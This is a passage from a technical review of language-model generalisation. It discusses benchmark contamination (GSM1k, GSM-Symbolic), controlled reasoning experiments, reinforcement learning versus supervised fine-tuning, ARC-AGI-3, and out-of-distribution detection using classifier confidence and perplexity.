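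The comparison between GSM8K and GSM1k depends on the two sets being equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems or 4.07 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K also each did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because neither can solve many such problems.

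The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k, a set of newly written problems, was about 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

To see whether memorised problems explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K:

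average log-probability per character = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here c is the number of characters in a problem, and each term is the log-probability of the next piece of text given everything before it. A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Models that gave GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation.) One of the models with the largest drops gave GSM8K a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability and had almost no drop, even though a few GSM8K problems were in their training data.

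Contamination is therefore only part of the explanation. A developer can also fit a model to GSM8K indirectly, by collecting similar training problems or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on it. A model whose score drops may still be able to solve problems it hasn't memorised. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models' drops may be small because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not the problems were in their training data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to filter the data for just one of its models.

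*Excess Separability* (2026) lists other explanations for the GSM1k result. The new problems could be harder in some way that nobody matched, or the models could have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its contents. Scores alone can't distinguish these from memorisation. The paper proposes first checking that superficial features aren't enough to tell the two sets apart, which would show that the matching worked, and then looking for differences in the model's internal activations.

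Some models still scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K in 2026. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2–7% for the SDAR family of chat models. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 86.13% on GSM8K and 82.57% on GSM1k.

### GSM-Symbolic: the same problems with different numbers

An easier method is to alter the original problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 problems that require the same steps as the originals. They also made versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version called NoOp with an irrelevant remark added.

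The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
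| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names, which is hard to explain if the models had learned a general procedure. But extra conditions make a problem harder for anyone, so the results on those problems are weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity, and the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, barely fell on them.

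The irrelevant remarks caused the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The wording suggests that the donation matters, and some people would probably subtract it too. Human scores on these problems would help show whether the errors come from poor reasoning or misleading questions.

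Gemma-7b's apparent 24-point drop, the largest in the paper for new names and numbers, is probably not real. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have different scores on the original problems, 50% and 33%, but identical scores and error margins on the altered ones, which looks like a copying error.

### Are the GSM-Symbolic drops real?

The original score comes from only 100 problems. For a model with 87% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or 3.4 percentage points, so a drop of a few points could easily be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the originals as exact in their significance test. They acknowledge that the drops would not be statistically significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov.

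Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. In a simplified notation, their fuller statistical model is:

log-odds of a correct answer = aₜ + b × V + c × γ

The term aₜ is the baseline for template t, and V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one. The term γ measures the size of the numbers in a problem by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text, so 44 and 58 give about 3.4, while 440 and 580 give about 5.4. A negative b means that alteration lowers accuracy.

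Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models had a significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered minor. Adding γ to account for this removed the significant effect in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop was also no longer significant when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so at least one model struggled mostly with the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

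This is a good argument against a general claim about language models, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a test with 100 templates can miss a real drop of two or three points. It also provides little evidence about stronger models, since all 20 have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses altered problems to test whether a model is mostly recalling answers when it skips the steps. Qwen-2.5-7B gained 68.0 percentage points on GSM8K from writing out its steps, and 65.4 on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in the problems. If the model had mostly been recalling answers, the two gains should have differed more.

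### Newer models and other benchmarks

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including several released in 2025, on GSM-Symbolic, GSM-Plus (another collection of altered GSM8K problems) and its own rewrites. These rewrites keep the calculation and the answer but change the story. For example, a problem about bacteria infecting people might become one about a rumour spreading. The table shows the change in accuracy from GSM8K, in percentage points.

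| Model | Paraphrase | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Plus | New story | GSM-Symbolic with new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | −1.28 | −3.83 | −2.59 | −7.60 |
| o3 | −0.19 | −2.18 | −5.06 | −3.36 | −8.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.82 | −0.86 | −4.15 | −3.49 | −6.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.07 | −3.40 | −5.81 | −6.84 | −9.73 |

New names and numbers lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about one point. The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret because of how Singh and colleagues selected the rewrites. They gave each rewrite to three older models and, if all three solved it, kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. The originals were not filtered this way, so the rewrites are more likely to be problems that models get wrong. With the strictest version of the filter, the average drop reached about 28%. People checked that the rewrites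 made sense, but the selection still helps to produce the gap, as it does in BOSS, which favours hard datasets.

Comparing older and newer problems can help separate memorisation from difficulty. *AlgoBench* (2026) tests GPT-4o on published programming problems and on altered versions that require a different algorithm. The model solved 82.4% of the originals and 44.2% of the altered versions for problems from 2020, and 63.8% and 40.7% for problems from 2024. The score on the originals fell by 18.6 points and the score on the altered versions by only 3.5, which suggests that memorisation helped with the older problems. But a 23.1-point gap remained for 2024, when GPT-4o had much less chance to memorise solutions, so most of the gap probably comes from the altered problems being harder.

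*BenchChecker* (2026) removes problems that seem contaminated from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The success rates of seven leading systems built on Claude 4 models fell by 8–11% in relative terms. For bugs that take a programmer one to four hours, all ten leading systems lost more than 20%. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but removing problems also changes the average difficulty of those that remain.

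Some tests show little or no effect. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested five models on writing university-level proofs. They passed only 1.1 percentage points more often when a solution was available online, and the difference was not significant for any model.

A low score on a new test may also be due to errors in the test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts checked six physics benchmarks and found faulty questions or marking in all of them. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's reported score was 32.29%, but it scored over 87% on the problems that the experts retained. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the retained problems may be easier, but it would have been a serious mistake to read the 32% as a failure to generalise.

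### Training a model on two operations

Researchers can avoid the problem of an unknown training set by training a model themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation rotates each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other shifts the letters one position to the left, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. In each problem, the model applies two operations in a row and writes the intermediate string before the answer.

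| Test | Example of training problems | Example of test problems | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | rotate twice | rotate twice | 100% |
| New combination | rotate twice; rotate and shift, in either order | shift twice | 0.01% |
| Partly new operations | rotate twice | rotate and shift | 0% |
| Entirely new operations | rotate twice | shift twice | 0% |

The last two rows are unsurprising because a model that has never encountered the shift has no way to know what the instruction means, and neither would a person. The new combination is a better test because the model had practised both operations. It still failed almost every time, writing the intermediate steps correctly in 100% of cases but the final answer correctly in only 0.01%.

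Rotating and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then rotating, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. A model trained on one order and tested on the other always got the answer right but the steps wrong. Zhao and colleagues take such mismatches between steps and answers as evidence that the written steps imitate training examples rather than derive the answer logically.

They also give a mathematical bound. It states that, with high probability:

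test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When there is no overlap, the bound is at least 2B. Error can never exceed B, so the bound rules nothing out and doesn't show that models must fail on unfamiliar problems.

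When Zhao and colleagues added unseen problems to the training data, a model learned them quickly even when they made up only 0.015% of the data. Such a small amount of relevant data can turn total failure into success, which makes it harder to guess what kinds of problems an internet-trained model has already learned to solve.

### Learning the steps and combining them

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got much better results on a similar task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on sequences of symbols and five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates, then tested it on longer chains of operations than those used in fine-tuning.

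| Fine-tuning data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, with CoT | 91.80 | 63.13 | 36.27 | 22.27 |
| 3-step chains, with CoT | 99.33 | 95.73 | 88.87 | 79.27 |
| 3- and 5-step chains, with CoT | 100.00 | 97.87 | 94.00 | 90.40 |
| 3-step chains, without CoT | 75.87 | 30.20 | 11.00 | 5.13 |

The researchers explain the benefit of CoT with another bound. If a problem has T steps, then:

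error on the whole problem ≤ C × (error on step 1 + … + error on step T)

C depends on the length of each step's output but not on the number of steps. A model can therefore solve a long problem it has never seen if it is good enough at every step. Without chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, it has to learn the whole problem at once.

The accuracy figures show that steps also become harder in longer problems. If each step had the same independent chance of an error, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps would fall from 91.8% on three steps to about 77% on nine (0.918³ ≈ 0.77), but it fell to 22%. One likely reason is that the model copies out the list of remaining operations at each step, and a list of nine is longer than any in its training data, so the individual steps are OOD too. Liang and colleagues have a version of the bound for this case, which adds a penalty for the difference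 between training steps and test steps.

Keeping track of the remaining operations still helps. When the researchers left one operation out of the multi-step training data, accuracy on seven-step problems was 85.37% with the full list at each step and 67.56% without it.

These results don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. Qwen3-4B had more operations to learn from and a format that made each step look much like the others. Its pretraining may well also have included reversing lists and removing duplicates. Using an existing model makes the experiment more realistic but brings back some of the uncertainty about what the model already knew.

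### When a model abandons a good method

A model can learn a sound method and then fail to use it on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program rewards the model's correct answers. For each problem, the model received the code of a function and one of its outputs, and had to find several inputs that would produce that output. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the inputs 23, 28, 73 and 78 all produce 23, because the first digit can be 2 or 7 and the second 3 or 8.

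An efficient solver works backwards like this, a method Pang and Wang call derivation. The alternative is enumeration, which means guessing whole inputs and checking them one by one. A separate language model classified each response as derivation or enumeration.

Training used 18 functions, outputs of 4–6 digits and two required answers. The ID test used the same settings with six new functions, and the OOD tests changed the settings:

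- more answers: 3–6 required
- longer outputs: 6–10 digits
- both of these changes together
- functions whose output has a different length from the input

Models could earn partial credit. If a problem required k answers and the model gave m, the score was the number of distinct correct answers, up to k, divided by the larger of k and m. For example, if a problem required four answers and the model gave five, three of them correct, it would score 3/5.

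The model reached about 90% on the ID test and stayed above 80% when it only had to give more answers. On functions that changed the length, it scored 6%. It used derivation in 85% of responses on the ID test, but in under 50% on the three harder OOD tests. In most failures, it listed guesses until the response reached its maximum length.

The model's behaviour changed in a harmful way on unfamiliar problems. This is some evidence that the model processes familiar and unfamiliar problems differently, though difficulty could have caused the change as easily as unfamiliarity. The model did not express doubt or give up, although one might hope for either response from a model that detected an unfamiliar problem.

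Pang and Wang then mixed in training problems with exactly one answer. These were less like the OOD tests, which all asked for several answers, and no harder than the original training problems. The model hardly changed in ID accuracy, but it used derivation almost twice as often on the OOD tests and scored much higher on them. Two models with similar ID scores can therefore perform very differently on OOD problems because they have learned different methods.

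Their use of "ID" is also unusually broad. The six functions in the ID test were new to the model, so another researcher could reasonably call that test OOD. Even researchers who know exactly what is in the training data have to decide which differences from it make a test OOD.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

The main alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Several earlier comparisons found that RL improved performance on tasks outside the training data, while SFT helped less or not at all, and the slogan "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes" became popular. However, Pang and Wang's results show that RL doesn't guarantee generalisation.

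In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparisons behind that slogan were unfair to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on other maths problems and on twelve general reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did about as well on maths but worse on the general tasks, which is consistent with the slogan.

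In that comparison, SFT used one correct solution per problem, while RL generated eight attempts. Hou and colleagues therefore gave SFT more data in stages:

1. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, the general score rose to slightly below that of RL.
2. With about 98,000 incorrect attempts added, it was about equal to that of RL. Incorrect attempts may help because many contain some correct steps.
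3. With a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, it was higher than that of RL.

The researchers think variety is the main reason. They identified 138 solution methods in the data, many of them rare, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones.

This is strong evidence that some of RL's advantage came from the amount and kind of data. It doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, though, because most of the best SFT data came from a model already trained with RL. SFT could be passing on what that model learned through RL.

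I would also be cautious about the general reasoning scores. MMLU-Pro, one of the tasks, has up to ten options per question, so guessing gives roughly 10%. The original model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem only 1.1%. A score so far below guessing suggests that the marking program often couldn't find an answer in the response. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning on unfamiliar tasks may therefore be better answer formatting.

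### ARC-AGI-3: a test designed to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes compared with human players. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

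Scores rose quickly. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The rise shows that the low scores in March did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. If the games stayed private, the rise also can't come from memorised solutions. Today's models can work out the rules of new games, at least of this kind.

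It's less clear how far the ability extends. After March, every developer knew what sort of game the test used and could build thousands of similar ones for training. Each test game would still be new, but the models would have practised working out the rules of such games. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a very small share of relevant examples was enough to turn failure into success. Better general reasoning would also raise the score, and we can't tell from the score alone how much came from reasoning or practice.

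Astra scored almost 30 points higher with a different setup, so the result measures the model and the software around it together. Some of the failures in March may also have come from the setup.

A more informative test would be to give both the March and the November models a new, unannounced kind of puzzle. If the November models did much better on it too, targeted practice would be an unlikely explanation. Even then, Boglioni and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another.

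### What the gap means in each case

With GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic, the reference point is a published test, not the whole training set. The gap combines the benefit of knowing that test with any difference in difficulty:

old score − new score = benefit of familiarity + difference in difficulty + chance

A gap near zero between a model's scores on old and new problems means that the old score was not much inflated. It doesn't mean that the model handles unfamiliar problems in general, because the new problems are still school maths, and the model may have trained on millions of similar ones.

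In controlled training, the gap is measured relative to the data that the experimenter supplied. Of the three gaps, this is the closest to the ID-OOD gap for a fine-tuned classifier, and the only one that can show which omission from the training data caused a failure. But the setup is less realistic, and we can infer little about a model trained on the internet from one trained on only two operations on letters.

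ARC-AGI-3 does not measure an ID-OOD gap because it has no matching set of familiar games to provide the ID score. Subtracting a model's score from the human score compares people with models, not familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. The test also becomes less OOD as developers train on similar games, even if its own games stay the same.

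## Film and business reviews: classifier confidence against perplexity

BOSS and the tests of reasoning models measured how well models perform on unfamiliar text, but not how well a score could detect it. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, in which Arora, Huang and He separated background shifts from semantic shifts, measures both on twelve pairs of datasets. It compares two OOD scores: a classifier's confidence in its answer and the probability a language model assigns to the text.

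### The two scores

A classifier gives each class a raw number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. If a review gets a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", its MSP is 0.88. Increasing the first logit to 4 raises the MSP to 0.98.

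Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a sign of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. They also warned against reading MSP as real confidence, because a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. MSP still separated the noise from the digits with an AUROC of 90%, since most digits had an even higher MSP.

The second score comes from a language model's probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens:

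perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x₍<t₎) )

High perplexity means improbable text. Arora and colleagues leave the minus sign out of the formula, so their score is the inverse of the usual perplexity and is higher for more probable text. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4 and its score under their formula is 0.25. Using the inverse doesn't change the AUROC.

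Dividing by T matters because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. At an average probability of 0.1 per token, a 20-token text has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a 200-token text 10⁻²⁰⁰, even if both are ordinary. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on newsgroup posts and tested it on much shorter film-review extracts. Without dividing by T, the AUROC was 0.8%, meaning that the model assigned nearly every extract a higher probability than nearly every post.

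### Why confidence should ignore style

Suppose that a text's background features, such as its style, are independent of its semantic features and of its label. Then, by Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

= p(φ_b | y) p(φ_s | y) p(y)

∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

The background term cancels in the last step because it is the same for every label. For instance, if the words of praise in a tweet have a probability of 0.02 in positive texts and 0.005 in negative ones, and the two labels are equally common, the probability of "positive" is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. If the tweet's hashtags have a probability of 0.001 under both labels, they multiply the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the result is still 0.8. An ideal classifier is therefore no less confident when the hashtags are strange. A language model estimates p(x), which includes the probability of the hashtags, so its score should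 fall.

Arora and colleagues checked the argument on artificial data with known probabilities. Each example had one of two labels and 200 numerical features. The semantic features averaged +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and the background features averaged 0 for both. The best classifier for this data gives every background feature a weight of zero.

Adding 0.5 to each of 160 background features would leave this classifier's confidence unchanged, so confidence would have an AUROC of 50%. The same change would lower the average log-density of the examples by 160 × 0.5² / 2 = 20. Log-densities normally vary by about 10 between examples, so the density score would reach an AUROC of roughly 90%. The simulation followed this pattern, and the AUROC for confidence did not improve however large the background shift became.

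For semantic shifts, the researchers varied how many semantic features the ID and OOD examples had in common. Confidence was generally the better score. The two converged near 100% when the examples shared no semantic features, and near chance when they shared all of them. (The paper also describes a larger overlap as a stronger shift, which must be a slip.)

The derivation applies to an ideal classifier. A real one learns from limited data and may still respond to background features, so MSP should be weak on background shifts but not necessarily at chance.

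### Twelve pairs of datasets

For MSP, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (110 million parameters) to classify the ID data. For perplexity, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to predict the next token of the same data. They also trained an "oracle" detector on the word counts of labelled ID and OOD examples to estimate how separable each ID/OOD pair was.

Three of the datasets contain reviews labelled as positive or negative: SST-2 (short extracts from film reviews), IMDb (whole film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of businesses). The other three, SNLI, MNLI and RTE, are for language inference. The researchers treated every pair of datasets within a task as a background shift. All figures are percentages.

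| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 97.9 | 66.2 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.6 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | 95.5 | 89.2 | 6.3 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 86.6 | 61.8 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 5.0 |
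| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | 90.1 | 67.5 | 22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 75.1 | 82.0 | −6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | 75.1 | 77.3 | −2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | 84.8 | 80.4 | 4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | 84.8 | 76.5 | 8.3 |

Perplexity was the better detector in eleven of the twelve pairs, as the derivation predicts. The oracle reached at least 96.7% on all of them, so the vocabulary alone was almost enough to tell the datasets apart.

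How easily a dataset was detected as out-of-distribution had little to do with how hard it was to classify. Perplexity separated Yelp from SST-2 almost perfectly, but the SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data. A perplexity filter would have sent most Yelp reviews to a person, although the classifier was 94% accurate on Yelp. Perplexity had a slightly lower AUROC for separating RTE from SNLI, yet the SNLI classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 points on RTE.

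MSP detected changes of source less well than perplexity did, but its AUROC tracked the fall in accuracy more closely. Across the twelve pairs, the rank correlation between the accuracy gap and the AUROC is 0.20 for perplexity and 0.83 for MSP. These figures are rough. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.7, and the pairs aren't independent because they reuse six datasets. But the difference also appears within each task. The correlations for sentiment are 0.26 for perplexity and 0.77 for MSP, and those for inference are 0.43 and 0.94.

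### Is MSP tracking the shift or the difficulty?

Each dataset in this experiment is also used for training, a control that BOSS lacks. Calderon and colleagues' formula can therefore separate the performance lost in transfer from the difference in difficulty between the datasets.

On Yelp, a classifier trained on Yelp scored 98.2% and one trained on SST-2 scored 94.4%, a transfer loss of 3.8 points. The ordinary gap of −0.6 points does not show this loss because Yelp is easier than SST-2. In the other direction, the ordinary gap was 9.3 points, but the Yelp classifier scored only 4.9 points lower on SST-2 than a classifier trained there. The transfer losses are similar, but the AUROC of MSP was 57.5% in the first direction and 85.9% in the second, so MSP seems to have picked up the difference in difficulty.

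The same calculation is possible for eight of the pairs. The four that mix RTE with SNLI or MNLI are excluded because RTE has two labels and the others have three, which the researchers merged into two where necessary. Across the eight pairs, MSP's AUROC has a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ordinary gap and 0.10 with the loss in transfer. Eight pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that MSP responds mainly to hard text, whether or not it is hard because it is unfamiliar.

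MSP is also an unreliable guide to the ordinary gap in other settings. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how long patients will survive, compares detection with performance loss over 16 combinations of task and shift. It tests MSP and two other scores, and finds no reliable relation for any of them. The rank correlation for one of these scores, HazardDev, was 0.05. Some easily detected shifts did little harm, while some that were only moderately detectable did serious harm.

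### When a good classifier makes a poor detector

A well-calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 90%, and likewise for other probabilities, so its average MSP equals its accuracy. If the SST-2 classifier were well calibrated on both datasets, its average MSP would be 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp. Two sets of scores with almost the same average usually overlap a lot, so we would expect an AUROC near 50% from a classifier that generalises well.

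The pair from RTE to SNLI takes this further. The classifier was more accurate on SNLI than on RTE, and the AUROC of MSP was 45.1%, so it was also slightly more confident there. (Part of the rise in accuracy may come from the merged labels. About two thirds of SNLI then falls under "not entailed", which a classifier could exploit by favouring that answer.)

Older results fit this explanation too. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used IMDb to train a simple classifier that averaged each review's word vectors. It was 88.1% accurate on new IMDb reviews, and its MSP distinguished them from product reviews with an AUROC of 95% and from extracts of professional film reviews with an AUROC of 94%. RoBERTa was 95.5% accurate on IMDb, but the AUROC of its MSP was only 82.6% for SST-2 and 67.1% for Yelp.

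The datasets differ and Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't report accuracy on the OOD reviews, so the comparison is only suggestive. A likely reason for the difference is that the older classifier had learned its vocabulary from IMDb alone and lost confidence when a product review used other words, which RoBERTa had already learned in pretraining. This would also explain why pretraining improved detection in Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. Much of the OOD text there had nothing to do with sentiment, so a larger vocabulary couldn't help the classifier find a correct label.

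### Unseen classes

For semantic shifts, Arora and colleagues trained on some classes of a dataset and used the rest as OOD data. They did this with HuffPost news stories, where the five most common categories were ID and the other 36 were OOD, and with Wikipedia text, where four of the 14 categories were ID.

| Dataset | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | Oracle AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost news | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
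| Wikipedia categories | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) outperformed perplexity both times. News stories in a new category have much the same style as the old ones, so the language model gives them fairly ordinary perplexity, but the classifier has no suitable label for them, so its confidence is lower.

The oracle scored lower than MSP on the news stories, although it was meant to estimate the best possible result. It relies on word counts, which miss much of what separates one news category from another, so it is an unreliable upper bound when the difference is subtle.

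Because they had tested only two pairs, the researchers also varied the size of each shift. They added between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 extracts, using Wikipedia for the ID set and public comments for the OOD set. Detection with perplexity improved as the added text got longer. They then moved news categories from the ID set to the OOD set, ten at a time, and detection with MSP improved as more categories moved.

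### HANS, the stress tests and the repetition failure

A low AUROC for MSP can also mean that a classifier is confidently wrong. Challenge datasets, which researchers build to expose a model's shortcuts, are useful for checking this. Arora and colleagues used eight, one of which consists of IMDb reviews that people edited slightly to reverse their sentiment. The other seven test a classifier trained on MNLI, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it.

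| Challenge set | What it changes | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IMDb | a few words, to reverse the sentiment | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| HANS | sentences from templates, with many shared words | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Negation | adds "and false is not true" | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| Spelling | one misspelt word in the premise | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" once | 42.4 | 61.7 |
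| Length mismatch | adds "and true is true" five times | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Numerical reasoning | problems about quantities | 27.5 | 75.8 |
| Antonym | swaps a word for its opposite | 4.5 | 55.3 |

HANS tests whether classifiers treat shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from another. This shortcut works on much of MNLI, and the classifier stays confident on HANS examples where it is misleading. A low AUROC for classifier confidence can therefore accompany either good generalisation or confident errors, and distinguishing the two requires labelled OOD data. Perplexity detected HANS examples very well because the HANS templates produce sentences unlike those in MNLI.

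On the other rule-based sets, perplexity did worse than chance. The Antonym result of 4.5% means that the language model nearly always assigned a higher probability to the altered text than to the ordinary MNLI text. The hypothesis in these examples repeats almost the whole premise, and language models assign high probability to text that repeats what came just before.

Because perplexity averages over tokens, repetition can lower the score of unusual text. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a perplexity of 10. Adding ten repeated tokens with a probability of 0.9 each lowers the perplexity of the whole text to 1 / √(0.1 × 0.9), or about 3.3, even though the repetition makes the text stranger to a human reader. Someone could therefore get past a perplexity filter by repeating a phrase.

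Reversing the score would turn 4.5% into 95.5%, but also the 98.3% for HANS into 1.7%. A detector could flag text that is too improbable or too probable, but it would need two thresholds and wrongly flag more ID text.

Short additions are hard to detect because most of the text hasn't changed. One misspelt word has little effect on the average over a whole example. That explains an AUROC near 50% for the spelling test, but not why it fell below chance, to 43.9%.

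There is some direct evidence that perplexity tracks unfamiliarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it as a proxy for how unfamiliar a statement is to a language model, and checks this on OLMo, whose training text is public. Statements with lower perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were more common in that text, and the correlation was high. The repetition failure is compatible with this, because a phrase can be rare in the training data and still be easy to predict the fifth time it appears in a row.

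### GNOME: combining two signals

Since each score works on a different kind of shift, Arora and colleagues suggested combining them. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents GNOME, a detector that also combines two scores. Both are Mahalanobis distances, which measure how far a text's internal representation is from those of the training data. One uses RoBERTa before fine-tuning and the other uses it afterwards.

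They had found that fine-tuning makes new classes easier to detect and background shifts harder. To see why, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and, at several points during fine-tuning, trained small classifiers (probes) on its representations to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy on SST-2 rose, while the probes and the detection of IMDb reviews got worse. The model was losing information that was irrelevant to sentiment but useful for telling the datasets apart. SST-2 extracts average 19 tokens and IMDb reviews 230, so length alone would separate most of them.

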